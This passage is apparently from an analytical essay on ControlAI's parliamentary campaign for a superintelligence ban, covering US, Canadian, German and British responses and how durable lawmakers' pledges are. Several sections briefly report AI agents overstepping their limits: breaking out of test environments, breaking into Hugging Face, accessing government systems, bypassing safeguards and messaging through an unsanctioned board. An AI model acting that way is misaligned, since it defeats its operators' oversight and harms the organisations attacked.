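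No Republican legislator appears to have joined the bill either. On 11 November, in an interview for the podcast *Machine Gods*, Casar was still suggesting that a different bill might attract Republican support. He proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI designing and building better AI) that would apply until people have better control of the situation. It would drop the September bill's permanent ban on superintelligence, its new department and most of its listed traits. Because it would be conditional, it would also be closer to the October 2025 statement and to the limits that some company chiefs were proposing by November. Casar called it a really important priority for the new Congress. But when asked how it would work, he pointed back to the September bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

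Both sponsors of the ban came from the left, but a bill on AI testing had a sponsor from each party. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, co-sponsored it.

This coalition is much narrower than the one behind the October 2025 statement, which included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as well as Susan Rice. Bannon and Sanders both oppose new data centres, and both attended a conference on AI in Washington in mid-September. But while a conservative could sign the institute's one-sentence statement without accepting its other signers' views, supporting the bill would mean accepting a new cabinet department and sponsors who speak of "AI oligarchs".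 In June, Sanders had also proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund. A Republican who wanted a ban might reasonably wait for a bill from another sponsor.

Even with a Democratic Congress, the sponsors would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Either would require a large shift in opinion among Republicans, so having no Republican sponsor is a serious weakness.

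### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI also lobbies in Washington. By its own count, it met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The 18 members are roughly one in 30 of the 535 voting members of Congress. If each office belonged to a different member, the group reached about one in six.

In Washington, ControlAI mostly met staff, whereas nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings in Britain were with parliamentarians in person. Members of Congress have far more staff than British MPs and rely on them for policy advice, so meeting a well-informed assistant can be valuable. But an assistant cannot sponsor a bill or publicly endorse a statement. The American campaign also moved more slowly, at two legislators a month compared with about seven in Britain.

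The American campaign probably relied more on messages from ordinary citizens, but nobody has published an estimate of how many American politicians changed their position as a result.

Nothing so far links ControlAI to the bill from Sanders and Casar, who did not mention the group when they announced it. The American bill and ControlAI's British draft both prohibit "precursors" to superintelligence, including hacking and automated AI research. But ControlAI had published similar proposals for anyone to use, and two sets of drafters could easily have thought of banning the most dangerous abilities independently. The group's meetings with 18 legislators may have made the subject more familiar in Congress.

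### Canada's call for a treaty

In Canada, ControlAI briefed about 100 lawmakers, and parliamentary committees held hearings. In June 2026, more than 30 lawmakers publicly backed an international treaty to ban superintelligence. They sought a ban from the start, whereas ControlAI's first British statement had asked only for binding regulation.

The stronger request in Canada seems to have won about the same share of legislators as the milder one in Britain. If all 30 Canadian supporters sit in the federal Parliament, which has 343 MPs and 105 senators, they make up about 6.7% of its members. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were about 6.6% of the members there. This does not show that British legislators would have signed something stronger if ControlAI had offered it, because the Canadians signed later, after a year of growing public concern and with the British list as an example.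 A milder text might also have attracted more Canadians.

Briefed lawmakers were probably less likely to sign in Canada than in Britain. The Canadian rate was 30% (30 out of 100), compared with about 48.5% for ControlAI's British campaign. One would expect this if a ban is harder to endorse than regulation. The comparison is rough because some Canadians may have signed without a briefing, as some British parliamentarians did.

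In Canada, the government negotiates and ratifies treaties, so a backbencher who supports a treaty can press ministers to seek one but cannot start the talks. It is unclear how the Canadian government responded to the June campaign.

Canada has an encouraging precedent in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, for which it brought countries together without waiting for every major military power. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still protected many people because each country that gave up its mines made some fields and roads safer. A superintelligence treaty would leave people in its member countries in just as much danger if one country outside it built a system that nobody could control. The Canadian proposal therefore depends on persuading the United States and China far more than the landmine treaty did.

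### Germany's stronger wording

ControlAI's text for German lawmakers also calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. It is unclear how many of them have signed.

The British request for binding rules on the developers of powerful models would have made less sense in Germany, where such rules largely exist already under the EU AI Act. In Britain, ControlAI could remind Labour MPs of a promise that their own government had not kept. This made it easier for nervous backbenchers to sign, but it also makes the first list of British supporters weaker evidence of support for a ban than the shorter Canadian list.

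## How the British government responded

At the start of 2026, British ministers wanted existing regulators to deal with AI wherever people used it. By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human control, and he wanted an international agreement to keep humans in charge. He did not promise a ban on superintelligence or an AI bill. The government had become far more worried, as the campaigners hoped, but there had also been incidents with AI agents that summer and cyber-attacks that autumn.

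### Regulation at the point of use

Before the Lords debate of January 2026, the House of Lords Library noted that the government and its predecessors had acknowledged the risk that people might lose control of AI. It quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had said that many experts take the risk seriously. The government disagreed with the campaigners mainly about how to address it.

On 20 May Narayan told the Commons that the government was building up the AI Security Institute, developing a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". According to Westminster Brief, an MP then pressed him on warnings that advanced AI might be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats.

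The policy did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. In August Narayan still defended voluntary testing of new models but did not rule out a law requiring it before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, which the House of Commons published, she noted that the OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

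Three days later, in a written statement to the Commons titled *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". He cited incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In each case people had set the task, and the agent had decided on its own how to carry it out over hours or days. He added that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold in a year. The newest models were improving even faster.

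ControlAI published its draft bill on the day of Narayan's statement, and the government rejected Alex Sobel's bill the next day. Ministers had therefore accepted much of the campaigners' evidence about AI agents but not their conclusion.

The government's position was unclear over the following weeks. In a letter on 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at Labour's annual conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. Breese reported that he therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

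The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copying material without permission to train a model may infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim from the owners, and a company that uses its own or licensed material can train lawfully. British courts have not settled the matter. In the best-known case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because there was no evidence that the training happened in Britain.

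A shortage of data centres is not a ban either, especially when the government plans to increase Britain's computing capacity twentyfold. If Narayan were right that nobody could lawfully build superintelligence in Britain, a law against it would cost British industry very little, which would be a reason to pass one.

On 11 September, Lord Goldsmith asked a different department, the Foreign Office, what it was discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligent AI. He had also signed the letter to Burnham from more than 70 parliamentarians, which was dated the same day. Lord Wood of Anfield answered on 28 September that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. He mentioned the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts and a British-chaired international network on testing AI. He did not name any talks about superintelligence or mention the G20,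 although Burnham promised in his speech at the same party conference that Britain would put AI "centre stage" during its G20 presidency and seek a "new global code".

On 12 October the government announced a package of defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That month it also proposed the inspection and testing powers in its cyber security bill. These powers were the closest ministers had come to the binding regulation promised in Labour's manifesto, because they would let an inspector examine a model before anyone outside the company used it.

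### Two committees ask for more

Select committees, in which backbenchers and sometimes peers examine government policy, were also asking for new rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) six days after he introduced his bill. The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Sir Desmond Swayne, another ControlAI supporter, is a member. But the committee focused on discrimination, privacy and access to remedies for people harmed by AI. Its members could want a new law for those reasons without believing superintelligence was near.

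Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with loss of control. On 13 October it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it was acting after testimony from whistleblowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security officials.

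The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose 11 members come from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats, published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release, hearing about an incident or getting a company to act on its advice.

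At present, if the institute concludes that a model can evade its safeguards but the developer considers it safe, the institute can try to persuade the company to delay the release but cannot order it to. The committee listed this lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British policy and recommended ways to close each one. It also wanted legal access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, compulsory reporting of incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers might also need a statutory duty to prevent harm.

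Much of this resembles ControlAI's draft bill without the ban on superintelligence, but regulators in other industries have similar powers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the committee borrowed from the campaign. The summary and chapter titles of *Guardrails for growth* do not mention ControlAI, superintelligence or extinction. In the summary, the committee blames falling trust in AI on agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It is unclear whether ControlAI or its supporters gave evidence.

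The committee focused on what Britain could do at home in the short and medium term. It left the international question for the next stage of its inquiry and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham made his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. Three days earlier, attackers had hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data. Officials had shut down some online services as a precaution, but regular payments continued, according to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

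When Byrne asked about AI that improves AI, Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*, Politics.co.uk).

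They were concerned that recursive self-improvement might come to need no human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The institute stressed that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports a figure from the letter that suggests how far companies have already gone: OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

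Burnham was somewhat more definite than his advisers. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that countries must agree on a core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
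- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee is supposed to make the most of AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, so it will also consider the growth policy.

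The government had also added £500 million in the Budget for cyber defence, testing advanced AI and protecting public services. It had promised to pass its cyber security bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. None of these measures would ban companies from developing AI that improves itself.

### What the campaigners asked for and what they got

The campaigners did not all want the same thing, so the announcement gave some of them much more than others. The table compares the announcement with their main requests.

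| Request | Who made it | Burnham's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | ControlAI's first statement | Asks companies to be open and offers testing; no AI bill |
| A British ban on superintelligence | Sobel's bill and the September letter | No |
| An international ban | Lord Fairfax and Ben Lake | An agreement on guardrails, with no ban |
| Use of the G20 presidency | The September letter and Ben Lake | Yes |
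| Recognition of superintelligence as a security threat | ControlAI's first statement and Baroness Berger | A warning about self-improving AI; superintelligence not named |
| Recognition of the risk of extinction | Lord Fairfax and Baroness Foster | No |
| An emergency power to shut down AI | Sobel's amendment | A principle that people can step in, with no new legal power |
| Independent testing | Baroness Berger | Yes in principle, with no legal duty so far |
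| Support for AI in science and medicine | ControlAI's first statement | Yes |

The British government took up the issue at the G20 but did not pursue the ban on superintelligence that campaigners wanted. It made a request to companies instead of introducing binding regulation, so even parliamentarians who had signed only ControlAI's milder statement were still waiting for what they had asked for. The inspection powers in the cyber security bill offered them some encouragement, although those had come the month before.

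The guardrail on control could become much stricter than it sounds. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that no known method ensures that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. If the G20 refused to let companies build more capable models until such methods existed, it would be imposing something close to the first condition in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, that scientists broadly agree superintelligence will be safe and controllable. Burnham has not proposed this. His guardrails describe how AI should behave but don't specify any consequences for companies whose AI violates them.

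Suppose a company wants to use M, the imaginary model that beats leading specialists in 16 of 20 fields, to design M's successor without human involvement. ControlAI's draft bill would make this a crime. Under Burnham's guardrails, the company would tell governments about the risks and let independent experts examine its precautions. If the experts concluded that nobody could control the successor, going ahead would break the principle of human control, but the company could still do so until countries agree on penalties and on who would impose them.

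ControlAI's reaction to the announcement is unclear, but its leader had already rejected a gradual approach. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" before banning superintelligence. By that standard, Burnham had accepted the warning but delayed acting on it. A more patient campaigner might answer that countries will not negotiate a ban until their leaders publicly admit there is a problem, and that Burnham had now done so.

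### Access to ministers

Ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and about one with ControlAI in the period that lgonza and the co-author studied. The two counted 314 meetings about AI at the technology department alone, roughly five a week, and none was with ControlAI. Industry representatives outnumbered others there by almost nine to one.

The figure of 530 meetings is striking partly because it compares a whole industry with one small group. The meetings involved more than 50 organisations, so if each meeting was with a single organisation, the average was at most about ten each. That is still far more than ControlAI had, but the gap is much smaller than 530 to one.

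The official disclosures do not cover meetings with special advisers (political staff who work closely with ministers) or with backbenchers and peers, ControlAI's main targets. This count therefore includes almost none of the campaign's more than 160 meetings, including its briefing at the prime minister's office, or of any lobbying of MPs by the companies.

People also move between government and the industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in her September letter. A former adviser may know whom to call and what would persuade them, and counting meetings doesn't measure that advantage.

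The disclosures end before the year in which policy changed, so they cannot show who influenced Burnham. The companies may not have been arguing against intervention by then. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading laboratories were becoming worried about the speed of development and thought that "intervention is needed". Access may have helped the industry shape the rules more than avoid them.

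### What changed the government's mind

When asked about his conversations with AI companies, Burnham said his intervention had come from those talks, the AI Security Institute and discussions with other leaders, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before. He did not list campaigners as an influence, but this is only weak evidence that they had none, since a prime minister has little reason to credit people whose main demand he has just rejected.

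Burnham's account is also incomplete. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, before the institute's letter arrived in late November. The letter reached him one day before he spoke, and officials are unlikely to have designed four guardrails, an international compact and a cabinet committee overnight. More probably, the institute had been advising Downing Street for some time, and the letter gave him a public, authoritative reason for a plan that was almost ready.

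The attack on the benefits department came too late to explain the plan. It also illustrates the danger of people using AI as a weapon, while Burnham's core principle is about AI that escapes everyone's control. The attack and others like it better explain his urgency about cyber defence. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

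The summer's incidents fit the timing of the government's response better than parliamentary pressure does. During the debates and the shutdown amendment of early 2026, ministers kept saying they would regulate AI at the point of use. After AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real organisations, Narayan reported to Parliament, the government proposed inspection powers and Burnham took up the subject himself. If parliamentary pressure had been enough on its own, the government would probably have moved further before July.

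But Britain also changed its prime minister. At an evidence session that month, a committee chair cited a Financial Times report that the new prime minister's team was worried about an American model of "unfettered tech boosterism", according to UK Parliament's transcript. By early September Narayan was attending Cabinet. Burnham may have been more willing than his predecessor to restrain AI companies even before the incidents gave him a reason to.

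The details of the announcement suggest that the AI companies influenced it. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. Amodei proposed evaluators inside companies in an essay published the same day, two days after he and Burnham spoke. Like Amodei, Burnham asked for safeguards but not a ban. However, Byrne's committee had also recommended independent checks, and Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed the committee's report.

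The campaign's best claim to have influenced the government is over the G20. The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham on 11 September asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on superintelligence, and before the end of the month he had promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency. The timing is consistent with direct influence, but Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, and a prime minister looking for a subject on which Britain could lead might well have chosen AI without the letter. The fourth guardrail, like ControlAI's first statement, includes praise for AI's use in science and medicine, but politicians of all kinds say this.

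ControlAI briefed officials or advisers at the prime minister's office by early May. They probably worked for Burnham's predecessor, since people were still calling Burnham's team new in July. Some may have stayed on or passed the material to their successors, but nobody has shown that Burnham read it.

The campaign's indirect influence is harder to judge. Two years of briefings may have helped MPs understand the incidents when they happened, and a minister can discuss an idea with less embarrassment when more than 100 colleagues have supported it. Sobel attended the 30 November session because he chairs a committee. Even so, Burnham had arrived intending to speak about AI. He told the chair at the start that he had "something significant to say" on the subject, before Byrne or anyone else had asked about it.

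The incidents and the warnings from officials and companies explain the timing and content of the new policy better than the campaign does. The campaign may have made the government move sooner or choose the G20, but it did not persuade ministers to accept a prohibition.

Dated drafts of the G20 plan would help show how much the campaign contributed. If officials were already planning in August to put AI at the top of the agenda, the September letter did not give them the idea. If the plan first appeared the following week, in a note that discussed the letter, the campaign would deserve much more credit. The institute's earlier advice would show whether Burnham had received the November warning privately months earlier. Disclosures of ministers' meetings in the second half of 2026 could show whom he and Narayan met, but not what persuaded them.

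A comparison with Australia could also help show whether the campaign or the attacks changed British policy. AI agents attacked government bodies there too, but ControlAI is not known to have run a similar campaign. If the Australian government changed course as sharply as Burnham's did, the attacks alone were probably enough. Otherwise, the British campaign would look more important, though the difference could also reflect Britain's planning for its 2027 G20 presidency, which has no Australian equivalent.

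## Whether the pledges lasted

Nobody is known to have withdrawn from the October 2025 statement, ControlAI's British statement or the September 2026 letter. This is weaker evidence of commitment than it sounds, because the lists are recent, the campaigns have no reason to publicise a withdrawal, and most signers have not had to give anything up to stay listed. A commitment is durable if it still affects what a signer does after time has passed, when acting on it requires a sacrifice, or after the signer has taken office.

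### Five tests

Signers can show commitment by repeating the position, agreeing to a stronger request, spending parliamentary time on it, voting for it against the party line, and keeping to it in government. In the table, "not yet faced" means that no signer is known to have had the chance to pass or fail that test.

| Test | October 2025 statement | ControlAI's UK statement | September 2026 letter | United States and Canada |
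|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | Some did, including Bannon, Beck and Rice | Some did, in debates and articles | Too early to judge | Casar did, but asked for less |
| Accepts a stronger request | A few did, including Browne and Fry | At least four signed the September letter | Not yet faced | Not yet faced |
| Spends parliamentary time on it | Few signers sit in a legislature; Browne spoke | A minority did | Goldsmith asked a question; otherwise unclear | Sanders and Casar introduced a bill; unclear in Canada |
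| Votes for it against the party line | Not yet faced | Not yet faced | Not yet faced | Not yet faced |
| Keeps to it in government | Not yet faced | Faced in Wales and Northern Ireland; result unclear | Not yet faced | Not yet faced |

Most supporters do not seem to have repeated the position publicly. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author count 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from ControlAI's briefings. If each came from a different supporter, 16% of the 125 who had signed by May 2026 made one.

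The actor Stephen Fry signed the October 2025 statement and later urged MPs to introduce ControlAI's bill, in an endorsement that ControlAI publishes. Backing a bill is a more definite step than signing a one-sentence statement with no means of enforcement. But Fry is not a legislator, so he faces no pressure from a party whip.

ControlAI also now asks for more than it did when it began collecting names. On the page with Fry's endorsement, it invites visitors to ask their MP for a law prohibiting superintelligence, and it shows pictures of supporters such as Viscount Camrose and Anneliese Dodds, who signed a request for regulation. A supporter who strongly objected to a ban could ask the group to remove their picture, so leaving it there is slight evidence that they tolerate the stronger request, though many have probably never looked at the page.

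No legislature is known to have voted on a prohibition, so nobody has had to choose between keeping this pledge and voting with their party.

### What signatories did next

Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative former environment minister, has one of the clearest records. In late 2025 City AM named him and Lord Browne as leaders of more than 100 parliamentarians calling for stricter regulation. In January 2026 he asked in the Lords for a prohibition. He later signed the September letter, and on the day it was dated he questioned the Foreign Office about superintelligence. He has therefore repeated his position and backed a stronger one. He had little to lose by this, because he is a peer whose party is in opposition.

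Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, took a bigger risk by tabling an amendment to his own government's bill and then introducing a ban that ministers had already rejected. He is not known to have suffered for it, and he was still chairing a select committee in November.

Other signatories have given up or lost positions over different causes. Dodds resigned as a minister in February 2025 over cuts to foreign aid. In July that year, three Labour MPs on ControlAI's list, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman, lost their places in the parliamentary party for several months after rebelling over welfare cuts. Some signatories will therefore risk their careers for something they believe in, but none is known to have done so over superintelligence. Duncan-Jordan had an easy opportunity to raise it when he opened a debate on AI in July 2026, but he concentrated on other subjects.

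Jo Platt, a Labour MP, is the signatory closest to power. On 27 July 2026 she became one of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's three parliamentary private secretaries, unpaid aides who keep him in touch with backbenchers. She had backed him for the leadership and first entered Parliament in 2017, succeeding him as MP for Leigh. Platt is not a minister, but the government expects such aides to vote with it. Six weeks after her appointment, it rejected Sobel's bill. She may have argued for the bill in private, since her job includes telling Burnham what MPs think, but aides normally keep such advice to themselves.

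Heledd Fychan of Plaid Cymru moved from opposition into government in May 2026, when she joined the Welsh cabinet as minister for culture and sport and also became the government's chief whip. Her pledge is hard to test because the UK Parliament, not the Senedd, would pass any law on the developers of powerful AI. She could still ask her colleagues to press the UK government for one, but it is unclear whether she has. The same limit applies to Naomi Long of the Alliance Party, Northern Ireland's justice minister.

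No signatory appears to have become a UK minister when Burnham formed his government in July 2026. Ambitious MPs may avoid pledges that could embarrass them later, while former ministers are freer to sign. Camrose, for instance, backed the campaign only after he stopped being minister for AI. Few signatories are therefore likely to become ministers soon, and the pledge would be hardest to keep in office.

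lgonza and the co-author counted the 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, two days before Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments. About 25 of the supporters had to win their seats again or leave. Fychan won re-election, but it is unclear how many of the others did. ControlAI was still advertising "over 125" lawmakers in August, though some may no longer have held office.

### How a pledge can bind

None of these statements is legally binding. A pledge puts pressure on a politician only if someone remembers it, notices when the politician breaks it, and tells voters who care enough to change their vote. A politician who expects this may keep the pledge to avoid embarrassment.

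In survey experiments for *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments*, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling described hypothetical politicians to American voters and varied whether the politician had made a pledge and what the politician did afterwards. This separates the effect of a pledge from the character of the people who choose to make one. Voters saw a pledge as a firmer commitment than an ordinary statement of position and judged politicians more harshly for breaking one.

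In such an experiment, though, the researchers tell every respondent about the pledge, whereas few voters in a real constituency know whether their MP is on ControlAI's list. Even famous promises seem to change few votes. Researchers who surveyed 6,233 people around Denmark's 2019 election estimated that the most prominent pledges changed vote choice by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the electorate.

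Platt won her seat in 2024 by 21.6 points. If she broke her AI pledge and lost 2.1 points of the vote, all to her nearest rival, her lead would shrink by 4.2 points to 17.4. An MP with a lead of less than 4.2 points could lose their seat. But the 2.1-point loss assumes that voters care about the pledge as much as about the main promises of a national campaign, which is very generous.

British voters have punished a broken pledge when they knew about it. Before the 2010 election, Liberal Democrat candidates signed a student union pledge to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition that almost trebled the maximum fee. In the Commons vote that December, 21 of its MPs kept the pledge and a slightly larger group, including the party leader Nick Clegg, voted for the rise. At the next election the party fell from 57 seats to eight. Many voters also disliked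 the coalition itself, but the pledge made the reversal easy to describe, because the public record showed that MPs had voted for a rise they had promised to oppose.

Political scientists trust party promises more than most voters do. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They found that many parties that enter government are highly likely to keep their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties that stay out. Labour's unkept promise to regulate the most powerful AI models therefore can't be dismissed as normal behaviour for politicians. The finding also suggests a charitable reading of ControlAI's supporters, most of whom are backbenchers, peers or members of small parties. Like a party out of office, they may fail to deliver because they lack power, even if they mean what they signed.

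Governing parties can lack control too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", but EU rules on free movement, among other things, kept it high. Britain similarly delayed its AI bill partly to stay in line with Washington, and a ban on superintelligence would depend even more on decisions in other countries. If a minister who had signed such a pledge before taking office failed to carry it out, they could blame the United States or China, perhaps rightly, and voters would find it hard to tell whether the pledge could have been kept.

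### A tax pledge and a nuclear pledge

The Taxpayer Protection Pledge is probably the most effective pledge in American politics. Americans for Tax Reform, a lobby group run by Grover Norquist, has asked candidates to sign it since 1986. Signers promise to oppose any rise in income tax rates, and any cut in tax deductions unless lower rates offset it. By 2012 nearly every Republican in Congress had signed.

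Norquist's pledge against tax rises works because voters can easily check whether politicians keep it. Congress often votes on taxes, the votes are public, and Norquist's group publicises violations. The Republicans who vote in primaries, where the party chooses its candidates, also dislike tax rises enough to punish politicians who break the pledge. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" in 1988 and agreed to an increase in 1990. His rival Pat Buchanan attacked him for it in the 1992 primaries, and Bush lost the presidency that autumn, though a weak economy also hurt him.

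Even this pledge has been open to interpretation. On 1 January 2013, many Republicans voted for a law that left the richest Americans with a higher tax rate than they had paid the day before. Norquist's group ruled that they had kept the pledge, since the old rates had expired at midnight and the new law was technically a cut. A pledge on superintelligence could leave far more room for interpretation, because "superintelligence" is harder to define than a tax rate.

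Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have no comparable way to punish anyone. In the United States, their opponents have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, has received more than $140 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It operates in both parties' primaries. An American candidate who endorses a ban may therefore risk punishment for keeping the pledge rather than for breaking it, which makes the endorsement better evidence of sincerity but harder to obtain.

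The parliamentary pledge for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer match. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons organises the pledge, and its former head, Beatrice Fihn, signed the October 2025 statement. Signers promise to work to get their own country to join the treaty. Well over a thousand legislators have signed, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and many of the signers are in countries that remain outside the treaty, including Britain, Germany and Australia.

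Anthony Albanese signed the pledge as an opposition politician in Australia. In 2018 he persuaded the Labor Party to promise that it would join the treaty in government, after taking account of matters such as verification and support from other countries. He became prime minister in May 2022, but Australia had still not signed the treaty when he won a second term three years later.

Albanese had repeated his position, strengthened it and put political effort into it. Anyone applying the first three tests in 2018 would have called him committed. His government made one small change in 2022, when Australia abstained in a United Nations vote on the treaty instead of voting against it as before. So the pledge may have had some influence, but far less than its wording implied.

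The Canadian lawmakers who called for a treaty against superintelligence in June 2026 are in much the same position as the people who signed the nuclear pledge, and their country also has a powerful ally with different plans. Albanese's record is a good reason not to assume that a signatory who becomes prime minister will act.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight campaigns that collected endorsements in Britain. They conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest and made unusually good use of its staff.

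| Campaign | What people signed or joined | Names | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement asking for binding AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | Call for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
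| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against net zero policies | About 50 signers | 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Online pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 councillors | 2 months |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Pledge to be a "climate voter" | 223,737 voters | 12 months |
| Results UK | Parliamentary groups on international development | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
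| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Parliamentary motion on a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years |

ControlAI's recruitment looks fast largely because its rate of 94 parliamentarians a year includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while the figures for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask cover only MPs. ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, recruited MPs at about the same rate, reaching 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs a year and the Big Ask about 118.

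The claim by lgonza and the co-author that ControlAI was more efficient than Zero Hour is also shaky. They credit ControlAI with about 31 parliamentarians a year for each of its three or so staff who briefed British politicians, but they estimate that Zero Hour had only one or two such staff. Zero Hour gained about 22 parliamentarians a year per person if it had two, but about 45, well above ControlAI's rate, if it had one.

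ControlAI's record is still impressive given how little support it started with. Climate campaigners were asking for action on a subject that Parliament already took seriously. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, whereas ControlAI had no well-known supporter in Parliament at first. lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI's campaign, the US congressman Ted Lieu. Zero Hour's average also covers later years, when it had probably won over the easiest supporters.

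The paper rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment and the People's Pledge as only "moderate", which is hard to accept. Labour MPs who signed for ControlAI were asking their government to keep a manifesto promise. The People's Pledge asked MPs to support a referendum that their party leaders opposed, and in October 2011, 81 Conservatives defied their whip to vote for one. It is unclear how many of the 81 had signed the pledge, but MPs who supported its aim had to choose between that aim and their party's whip, which ControlAI's supporters have not had to do.

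Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians, and none was about a new technology or an international ban on a weapon. lgonza and the co-author chose campaigns that were well known and relatively successful. To their credit, this sets a harder test for ControlAI. But the comparison cannot show how often a fast start leads to a law, because it leaves out campaigns that signed up many MPs and then disappeared.

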